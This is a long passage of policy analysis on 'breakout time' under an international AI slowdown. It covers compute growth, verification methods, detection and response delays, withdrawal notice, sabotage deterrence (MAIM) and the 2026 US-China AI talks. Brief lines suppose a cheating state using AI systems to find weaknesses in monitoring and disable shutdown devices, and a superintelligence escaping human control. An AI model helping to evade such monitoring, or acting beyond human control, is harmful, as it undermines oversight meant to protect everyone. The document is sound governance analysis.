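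In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, Daniel Kokotajlo said that after some years of a deal, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so a renewed race would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. If the deal collapses, he wants everyone to return roughly to where they were before it.

Forethought considers a scenario in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the final rush to superintelligence about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In Gan's model, a hundredfold increase in compute makes research only ten times as fast, but in the simple formula that would still cut the 12-month catch-up time to two and a half months.

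Under Plan A, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, each within easy reach of the other's forces. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its exposed data centres as it withdrew, because it couldn't defend them. Both would then fall back on stored chips, in proportions that matched the balance before the deal. The co-author argues that data centres further from the rival would be more likely to cause a war, or to survive because neither side thought them worth destroying.

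Forethought's first two objections concern speed. If a breakout takes only days, inspectors might detect it too late, especially if the cheater has millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also disable the shutdown devices beforehand and send troops to protect its data centres.

Forethought worries most that if one side cheated, the other would choose not to act. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040. China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of such retaliation to discourage an attack, but this plan depends on China attacking despite that threat. China would also weaken its position in the race that followed. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's active compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China would have only 8% of the stored chips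 and the United States 80%. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the physical economy.

The choice of locations complicates the plan by involving other governments. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries with their own interests. Friedman also doubts that deliberately making data centres vulnerable would produce stability.

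Even complete destruction would not restore the original breakout time. The co-author assumes that half the progress during the deal would come from algorithms and data, which would survive. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research and lets trailing countries catch up, so the United States and China would be much more alike when the deal collapsed than when it began. In Gan's model, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond.

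These weaknesses matter because the safeguard might well be needed. The co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Forethought suggests removing human hesitation by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's computing power before anyone could verify the violation. Both governments would also have to trust AI with that decision during a pause they adopted because they didn't yet trust AI.

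## How much of the time is left after detection and response

A rival cannot use the whole of a breakout time. Part of it passes before anyone notices the violation, part while governments decide whether to believe the evidence, and part while their response takes effect. What remains is the response window, the time a government can spend choosing what to do and still act before the program reaches the threshold:

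response window = breakout time − time to notice − time to believe − time to respond

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months. Inspectors notice something wrong after four months, and governments take three more to conclude that it is a violation. They try sanctions for four months, then military action for one. The delays add up to 12 months, so the window is zero. If the governments hesitated at all to impose sanctions after accepting the evidence, the program would finish first.

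These delays are illustrative, but two of them have some basis in the Iranian debate. Heinonen and Henderson expected that confirming almost any violation would take several months, and Gambill thought an attack on the enrichment plants would need a few weeks. The table compares the example with two faster arrangements. A negative window means the response comes that many months too late.

| Arrangement | Months to notice | Months to believe | Months to respond | Window if breakout takes 12 months | Window if it takes 6 months |
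|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent inspections, sanctions before force | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −6 |
| Infrequent inspections, force at once | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Continuous monitoring, response agreed in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Detection and response delays depend mostly on people and institutions, so they do not shrink when AI speeds up a rival's research. The program in the worked estimate had a central breakout time of about 11 months, with a 90% range of 3 to 35 months. The chance that any time is left after detection and response is about 95% if the delays total three months, but below one half if they total 12. Keeping that chance at 95% with 12 months of delays would require a central breakout time of about 3.2 years. Shortening the delays may well be easier than lengthening breakout time that much.

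### How soon inspectors would notice

MIRI's review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assesses how close the main verification methods are to being ready for use. It recommends tracking chips more than buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in MIRI's review |
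|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, given access |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot train a large model efficiently | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What each chip is computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
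| Re-running a sample of declared jobs | Whether the operator's log is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Power readings | What kind of work the chips are doing | Probably difficult against a determined state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim about a program | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |

Most of the technical methods in the review need years of development. Counting chips is the main exception, but a count does not show how a state is using its chips. To document that use, an operator could log every job and let inspectors check the log. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

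How much this would prove depends on the size of the errors. Dean and Larsen think their basic auditing method is too weak to verify a slowdown, and the 6% error mentioned earlier depends on extra measures. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 6% of a month's work is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. At that rate, the error would take 16 months to add up to 10^26 FLOP, so the same audit could be too loose for MIRI's limit but adequate for a higher one.

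Re-running declared jobs may also be hard. A commenter on *A system overview*, a 2026 design for checks of this kind, points out that an exact replay works only if all the software gives identical results each time. Engineers have shown that this is possible for one model answering queries, but extending it to every training run in a fleet would mean rebuilding much of the software and rechecking it after each update.

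Satellites and power use can reveal that a large site exists and is running, but they reveal little about what its chips are doing. Public tracking also has large gaps. Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10% to 20% of the computing power in the world's clusters in early 2025, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure hardware for AI chips, expect national agencies to search for violations and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. Reports from agencies and whistleblowers could cut the average delay considerably, but nobody can plan on them, since an insider may come forward in the first week or never.

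Opinions differ on whether this is enough to begin. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to miss. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could restart once the tools were ready.

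These views are compatible because the difficulty depends on the rule. If a data centre must be shut down, an inspector only has to notice that it is running, which might take days. If it may run models for customers, the inspector has to distinguish that work from training. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking whether permitted training stays within its limits is arguably harder still. Plan A would therefore at first allow chips only to run approved models, and add verified training later. Lui worries that researchers will put nearly all their effort into inference-only verification, the easier problem.

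Estimates of when better tools could be ready range from one year to a few years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, is less specific. It describes verification methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

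All of these estimates count from when the work is funded. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support the work in July 2026. Until the tools exist, an agreement that keeps data centres in use should assume that detection takes months.

### Chips that nobody can trace

Inspectors can watch only the chips they know about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project calculates that a state using only the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a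 decisive advantage.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The program in the earlier chip-destruction example was eight to ten months from the threshold with all its chips. A secret project with 1.5% of them would need about 44 years if progress were proportional to compute, or almost seven if four times the compute only doubled the speed. Even in the faster case, inspectors would have years to find the project. An open breakout with the declared chips would be far faster, so those chips matter more than the ones inspectors have lost track of when the breakout time is about a year.

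Readers of Plan A questioned its estimate that a secret project would take more than ten years. One asked why it would need that long for work that unrestricted companies would finish in about a year, especially when the plan requires companies to publish their research. One author replied that the secret project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million in early 2029 and uses roughly half of them for research. The project has about 1/200 of the world's research compute. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed, the project would take about 14 years to do a year's work.

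That reply is reasonable as long as progress depends heavily on compute. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another reader asked what would happen if the secret project developed a new, more brain-like design. The answer was that large jumps that need little compute have been rare. Ordinary progress would also weaken the estimate. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the secret project had access to the improvements, in under four years 1.5% of the chips could do what the full stock can do today. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress partly for this reason.

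Some fears about untraced hardware seem exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised training run so far, which used specialised AI chips, reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Inspectors could safely leave ordinary devices out of the count for now.

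The 98.5% itself is harder to accept. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute, so the total would be about two million, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. The range for smuggled chips alone is more than 40 times as wide. Epoch AI had to work from indictments and press investigations, and inspectors with access to Chinese sites and records could do much better. But they would start from records with very large gaps, and an agreement should not rely on the 98.5% until they have tested it.

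### Why periodic visits may not be enough

Because enrichment leaves a product behind, an inspector who visits a uranium plant once a month can weigh what went in and what came out, and work out how much enrichment took place in between. The Iran deal added continuous monitoring for some equipment, including the stored centrifuges, but much of the accounting could rely on material that would still be there at the next visit.

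A training run leaves much less physical evidence than uranium enrichment does. Chips look the same after a forbidden run as before it, and the resulting model is a file. A site like Colossus 2 might finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days, so it could complete several between monthly visits. An inspector would therefore need a record of what the chips had done since the last visit.

Visits could still catch a breakout that lasted many months, since the program would be doing forbidden research most of the time. Suppose inspectors come at intervals of d months and have a chance q of recognising a continuing violation on each visit. The average time to notice is then:

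average time to notice = d × (1/q − 1/2)

The next table assumes that each visit has a 50% chance of success. Four visits then give a 94% chance.

| Time between visits | Average time to notice | Longest wait for four visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 1 week | 10.5 days | 4 weeks |

With quarterly visits, a government might have to wait the full length of a one-year breakout to be fairly sure of catching a violation. Weekly visits would solve that problem if each gave an independent chance of detecting it. But if inspectors had no method for telling research from serving customers, more frequent visits would not help, because q would stay near zero.

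Continuous monitoring shortens the interval and also raises q, because cameras, power meters and job logs cover the time between visits. Reporting still adds some delay. If companies publish their compute totals every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, a switch to research could go unreported for that long.

Aarne and Petrie would extend oversight to the factories that make secure processors for AI chips, with cameras and a representative of each main bloc on site at all times. Testers would also take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Examining one in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and examining three in a thousand would raise this to 95%.

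Such close monitoring would expose commercial and military secrets, and in Gan's game-theoretic model governments would eventually refuse to pay for enough of it. But if a state may keep running large data centres during a pause, there is little alternative, because the same chips can be used for many purposes.

### From suspicion to belief

One suspicious reading rarely proves a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is breaking out, and then sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely during a breakout as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the 5% rises to 34%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises it to 84%, and a third to 98%.

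If the signs come a month apart, a government that wants to be 80% sure before it imposes sanctions has to wait one month after the first sign, and one that wants to be 95% sure before it attacks has to wait two. Mild responses can therefore begin sooner than severe ones. But the signs may share a source, in which case the second adds less certainty than this calculation assumes, and leaders may reject a conclusion that their analysts accept. Evidence about AI is also open to dispute because safety research and forbidden research can look alike, and the best evidence may come from an agency that does not want to reveal how it got it.

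Better communication could shorten some of these delays. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If a company had trained a forbidden model without its government's permission, the government could report it and invite inspectors to watch the model being shut down. But a government that was itself breaking out could use the same channel to send false reassurances, and a rival that waited to check them would lose time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A notification system would save the most time if a notice automatically gave inspectors the right to visit.

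### What each response could do in the time left

Resuming its own program is the easiest response for a government to order, because it requires no ally's consent. The value of this response depends on what the government fears. Suppose a state breaks out when it is 12 months from the threshold, while a rival six months ahead of it has stayed paused. If the rival takes seven months to notice and believe the violation, it will reach the threshold in month 13, one month after the violator. If it takes two months, it will reach the threshold in month 8, four months before the violator. If restarting the program takes another two months, those dates move to months 15 and 10.

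However, a government that restarts its own program does not stop the other one. If it agreed to the pause because it feared AI that nobody could control, two programs would now be working toward such AI, and the faster it moved, the sooner one of them would build it. For that government, restarting is useful mainly as a threat made before the other side breaks the pause.

Sanctions are slower and need partners. Finke finds two scenarios in the existing proposals. In one, violations might lead to sanctions or to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. In the other, signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, so the great powers would face only minor material pressure, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Cutting off a state's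 chip imports would also do little to stop a one-year breakout, which would rely mostly on chips already in the state's data centres. Sanctions could still matter if the breakout were expected to take several years, as it would with a small secret stock of chips.

Force is the only one of the three that could stop a program within weeks, but it requires the most certainty and risks war. A government that keeps force as a last resort has to subtract the time it spends on other measures from the breakout time. It could save time by preparing for an attack while sanctions are under way, but its rival might see the preparations and hurry.

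Plan A's shutdown messages would make the response almost immediate. Such speed matters because compute grows and also, according to Forethought, because a state that broke the rules after years of a slowdown could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the software techniques the agreement had banned.

### How much notice a departing state should give

When a state openly withdraws from an agreement, the others don't have to spend time noticing that it has left and deciding whether to believe it. The notice period therefore counts as part of their warning time. Finke would let a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft treaty.

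Finke is mainly concerned that a long notice period could trap members in the agreement while a state outside it built a data centre large enough to catch up with them. The four-month notice period matches the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. It is shorter than most notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, at the 28th percentile.

Four months leaves no time for detection. If members took two months to discover the construction and give notice, the outsider's site would open two months before they were free to respond. They might still keep their lead, since the outsider would need time to train a model there. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute, though good monitoring of chips might let them. Finke warns that the smallest sites the agreement restricts may eventually take less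 than four months to build.

If a member that wants to break out gives notice under the clause and obeys the limits for the four months, the others have 16 months before a 12-month breakout ends. Even the five-month response in the first example would leave them 11 months. A state in a hurry would have reason to cheat instead, and the notice period might then bind only the states that had complied. The rival that could have reached the threshold in month 13 would reach it in month 17 if it had to wait four months before resuming.

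An agreement could avoid this by releasing the other members as soon as one of them breaks it, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Finke points out that governments already dispute whether withdrawals are legitimate. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a dispute could easily last longer than four months, so the agreement should say who decides and how long they may take.

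## Whether a long breakout time would hold a rival back from sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI program can sabotage it now or wait for evidence of a breakout before acting. Sabotaging it now risks a war over a breakout that might never have happened, while waiting may leave too little time to respond. A long breakout time makes waiting safer, but only if the government believes the estimate and expects to be able to stop the program later.

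### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through AI. Other states would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence because it could overpower them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and later destroy data centres or their power supplies. If every state expected this, none would try to pull far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

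MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, which is also a suitable endpoint for a breakout estimate. They propose that states discuss what would provoke sabotage, escalate in steps, verify each other's work, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

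Critics doubt that states would believe a threat of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warn that constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argue that a state threatened with sabotage risks little more than losing its program, which it would also lose by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily to protect itself, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

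Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft treaty, about how fast automated research would lead to superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. They add that if Abecassis is right, verification could support an earlier limit with a wider safety margin. A target breakout time is one way to decide how wide that margin should be.

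In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 42% chance of serious sabotage, and multiplying all three gives a 25% chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's judgments, but they suggest that sabotage is likely enough to plan for.

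### When waiting is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows where breakout time enters the decision. Let L be the loss that a government expects if its rival reaches the threshold, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, p the chance that the rival will break out, and d the chance of noticing a breakout and acting before it succeeds. Then:

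expected loss from striking now = C + p(1 − s)L

expected loss from waiting = p[L − d(sL − C)]

A government that waits will attack only if its rival breaks out and it notices in time. Suppose an unstopped breakout means a loss of 100 (L), an attack means a loss of 20 (C), an attack has an 80% chance of success (s), and the rival has a 40% chance of breaking out if it isn't stopped first (p). Striking now has an expected loss of 28. Waiting has an expected loss of 16 if a later strike is certain to come in time, and 40 if it is certain to come too late. The two choices are equal when the chance of striking in time (d) is 50%.

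The earlier worked estimate had a central breakout time of about 11 months. The next table applies that estimate's proportional spread to a central estimate of two years.

| Central breakout time | Time needed to notice, believe and respond | Chance of acting in time | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 3 months | 95% | 17 |
| 11 months | 6 months | 80% | 21 |
| 11 months | 12 months | 45% | 29 |
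| 2 years | 12 months | 84% | 20 |

In the third row, waiting is slightly worse than striking now. Either lengthening the breakout time to two years or responding faster would make waiting the better choice.

Even a long breakout time gives a rival little reason to wait if the program will be harder to attack later. Suppose the program's owner is moving its chips into protected sites, which would cut a strike's chance of working from 80% to 40%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 32, even with a 95% chance of acting in time, so the rival government would do better to strike before the move. This is a serious problem for Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which would hide, disperse and harden a country's AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to destroy it. The finished protection might make an attack pointless, but a rival would have a strong reason to attack while the work was under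 way.

The other inputs can matter as much as the breakout time. The table below changes them from the main example.

| Change from the main example | Chance of acting in time needed to make waiting better |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| The government thinks a breakout is 70% likely | 86% |
| The government thinks a breakout is less than 25% likely | None: waiting is always better |
| A cyberattack costs 5 but works only 40% of the time | 79% |
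| An attack costs 35 because retaliation would be severe | None: waiting is always better |
| The loss if the rival succeeds is 60 | None: waiting is always better |

Fear of retaliation might prevent an open attack between nuclear powers even if the breakout time were short. Delaney expects China to worry that strikes on American soil would escalate, and points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Cyberattacks are cheaper and already common, so a breakout time long enough to discourage missile strikes might not discourage cyberattacks. But they might only delay a program, so an attacker might have to repeat them.

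The last row helps explain why building resilience is appealing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fueled conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr would also strengthen cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and disaster recovery across society, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. A government that could withstand a rival's success would have less reason to attack, whatever the breakout time. Protecting hospitals and power grids would also be less provocative than hiding data centres. But if a rival's superintelligence could escape human control or neutralise nuclear weapons, ordinary resilience might do very little to reduce the loss.

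### A cautious rival plans on the short end

The calculation above assumes that the government weighs every possible breakout time by its probability, but a defence ministry might plan on the worst plausible case instead. In the worked estimate, which has a 90% range of 3 to 35 months, that case is three months. A government that needed six months to respond would then assume it couldn't act in time and prefer to strike, even though the central estimate of 11 months favors waiting. Raising the central estimate to two years would move the low end only to about six and a half months.

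Uncertainty can also make a government hesitate, because a mistaken strike could start a war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead. The United States could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new model design that let China pull ahead with the chips it already had. Arnold fears that each side would come to expect an attack if it seemed close to superintelligence, and would therefore attack first. A breakout time would give both governments time to check an alarm, but only if both believed it, not just the program's owner.

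The rival has good reasons to dispute the estimate. In the earlier worked example, the program's breakout time was 24 months if automated research added nothing and about five months if it made algorithmic progress five times faster. The program's owner could present the first figure in good faith while its rival planned on the second. If the rival needed six months to respond, the owner would think the rival had 18 months to spare, while the rival would think it could not respond in time. American and Iranian negotiators also disagreed about centrifuge output, but their disagreement changed the estimated breakout time by less than a factor of two, and production records helped to narrow it.

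Past surprises would make a rival more suspicious. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might also deliberately understate its progress to avoid sabotage. Such deception is a greater problem for breakout estimates than for most other assurances, because a program's owner has a clear interest in making the time look long and holds most of the evidence.

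More transparency could settle some of these disputes but might also make a program easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. A list of chips and their locations, for example, supports a breakout estimate, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets. If better information raised the chance of a successful strike in the main example from 80% to 90%, waiting would require a 57% chance of acting in time instead of 50%. Inspections would probably raise the chance of acting in time by more than seven points, so they could still be worthwhile for both governments. AI inspections also carry a risk of theft. Arnold notes that the access needed to judge a rival's progress can also help a state copy it. The best compromise may be to give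 inspectors full access to the hardware, which would reveal little about training methods, and accept a wide range of estimates for the other inputs.

### A deadline that both sides can see

If a program's breakout time is certain to fall, a rival may have a reason to sabotage the program before that happens. As the section on a pause showed, breakout time could fall even while everyone kept to the rules, because a state went on adding chips. Suppose a program's central breakout time is two years at the start of an agreement and halves each year, while its rival needs six months to respond. The rival's chance of responding in time would be 98% at first, 84% after one year and 50% after two. With the values in the main example, by the end of the second year waiting would no longer be better for the rival than striking.

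The rival can wait rather than strike at the start, as long as it expects to be able to strike effectively later, and the breakout it fears may never come. But both governments can estimate roughly when a strike would stop being effective. The program's owner might protect its data centres before then, or break out early because it expects an attack. The rival, expecting either, might strike sooner, in which case a two-year breakout estimate would hold it back for much less than two years.

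Theories of preventive war explain why the two governments might fail to reach a deal. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell argued that a declining state may attack because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its own future strength. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year would take everything in both years. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now. If it fights, it can expect 1.4 in total, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most 1 in the first year, and in the second year need offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting then.

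If the declining state's chance of winning in the second year will be 50%, waiting is worth up to 1.5 minus the cost of war, so a generous enough offer in the first year can keep the peace. If its chance will be only 30%, waiting is worth at most 1.3 minus the same cost, and no first-year offer can make up for the loss. Both states would prefer a deal in which the rising state stayed generous in the second year, but the rising state would have no reason to keep that promise.

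AI makes such promises especially difficult. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any commitment that would bind the United States after it had gained a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put effective pressure on it. One possible remedy is to train the most capable American models not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a model without this safeguard. China would need to be able to verify this training, and the United States may not want to limit itself so much. Mazarr suggests that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

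The theory suggests that a slow decline in breakout time is much less dangerous than a fast one. If the time fell by a month or two a year, a government might accept compensation such as more inspections, access to chips or the right to add chips of its own, but no compensation might be large enough if the time halved every year. This is another argument for capping chips during a pause, since a steady breakout time of one year might reassure a rival more than a breakout time of two years that both sides knew would shrink to six months.

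### What a shared estimate could still do

An agreed breakout time would give governments a clearer warning sign than MAIM does. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China would never see an obvious moment to object. If the agreed breakout time were one year, negotiators could set chip limits that preserved it and treat any excess as a violation. A rival would then not have to judge each new data centre from scratch. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that deterrence can work without precise limits, as it does for large cyberattacks on the United States. That may be true, but a clear limit would still make false alarms less likely.

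The estimate could also help officials who want to wait. A minister who argues against an attack can point to the months remaining, propose a date for the next review and ask for better evidence before then. But this restraint can be weak. An estimate that Iran needed nine months to a year did not prevent the war of 2026, although it gave other officials and experts a basis for challenging claims that a bomb was weeks away.

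In negotiations, a shared estimate of breakout time would let the two sides trade different kinds of limits. One country might give up chips while the other deleted a more capable model, and both could check how much each concession changed the breakout time. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute estimate. The concessions might reassure a rival more than the estimate does. A state planning to break out would be reluctant to destroy half its chips, so doing so would be evidence that it had no such plan, and would also delay any breakout. In the main example, a rival that lowered its estimate of the chance of a breakout from 40% to just under 25% would have no reason to strike, whatever the breakout time.

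An agreement between the United States and China might reassure other countries less. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their models. Russia could not respond to a breakout by restarting a competitive program, so it would have fewer ways to use a year's warning. It might also have no access to the inspections behind the breakout time estimate. Including such states in the inspections would make the estimate more widely credible, but would also let more governments see the most sensitive sites.

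Talking about breakout time could create fears that governments do not yet have. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes preventive war over advanced AI more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarises the answer as that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and reports that Chinese experts mostly see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. A leader who shares that view has little reason to consider sabotage. To agree on a breakout time, negotiators would have to persuade that leader that a particular capability was dangerous enough for the time needed to reach it to matter.

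This is a reason for officials to present the number carefully, but a weak reason to avoid it. AI research at the leading companies has sped up considerably, and governments are likely to notice the danger with or without a breakout estimate. If they first notice it during a crisis, they will have no agreed way to judge how much time is left.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China began discussing some of these risks in 2026 but have not adopted anything like a breakout standard. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says they define that phrase differently and that a new trade board seemed designed to exclude AI and advanced chips from its bargaining. China also announced an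 AI dialogue after the visit. A US official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* wanted to keep non-state actors from obtaining the models, a danger both governments can discuss without questioning each other's programs.

The talks became more concrete in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings of potential threats. The leaders then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China used "AI". The two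 countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish joint guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It also reports Trump saying that they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement, but says Xi called for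 the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

None of the published official statements on AI from September or November mentions breakout time or specifies how much warning either country should have. The "early warnings" discussed in New York come closest, but they are notices of particular threats and do not measure how long a state would need to reach a dangerous capability. The incident channel could help a government explain a suspicious event before its rival reacted. But it does not limit chips or models, so it does not lengthen the time the rival would have to respond.

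*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would keep the dialogue this modest, with the two countries exchanging technical practices instead of holding arms-control-style negotiations, and with export controls excluded. That would probably make meetings easier to hold, and technical experts could use them to compare definitions of automated research or methods of estimating its speed. But a breakout agreement would eventually have to cover chips. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which may lengthen China's breakout time but leaves the American one unchanged. China has no comparable assurance about the American program and is unlikely to accept a standard that doesn't provide one.
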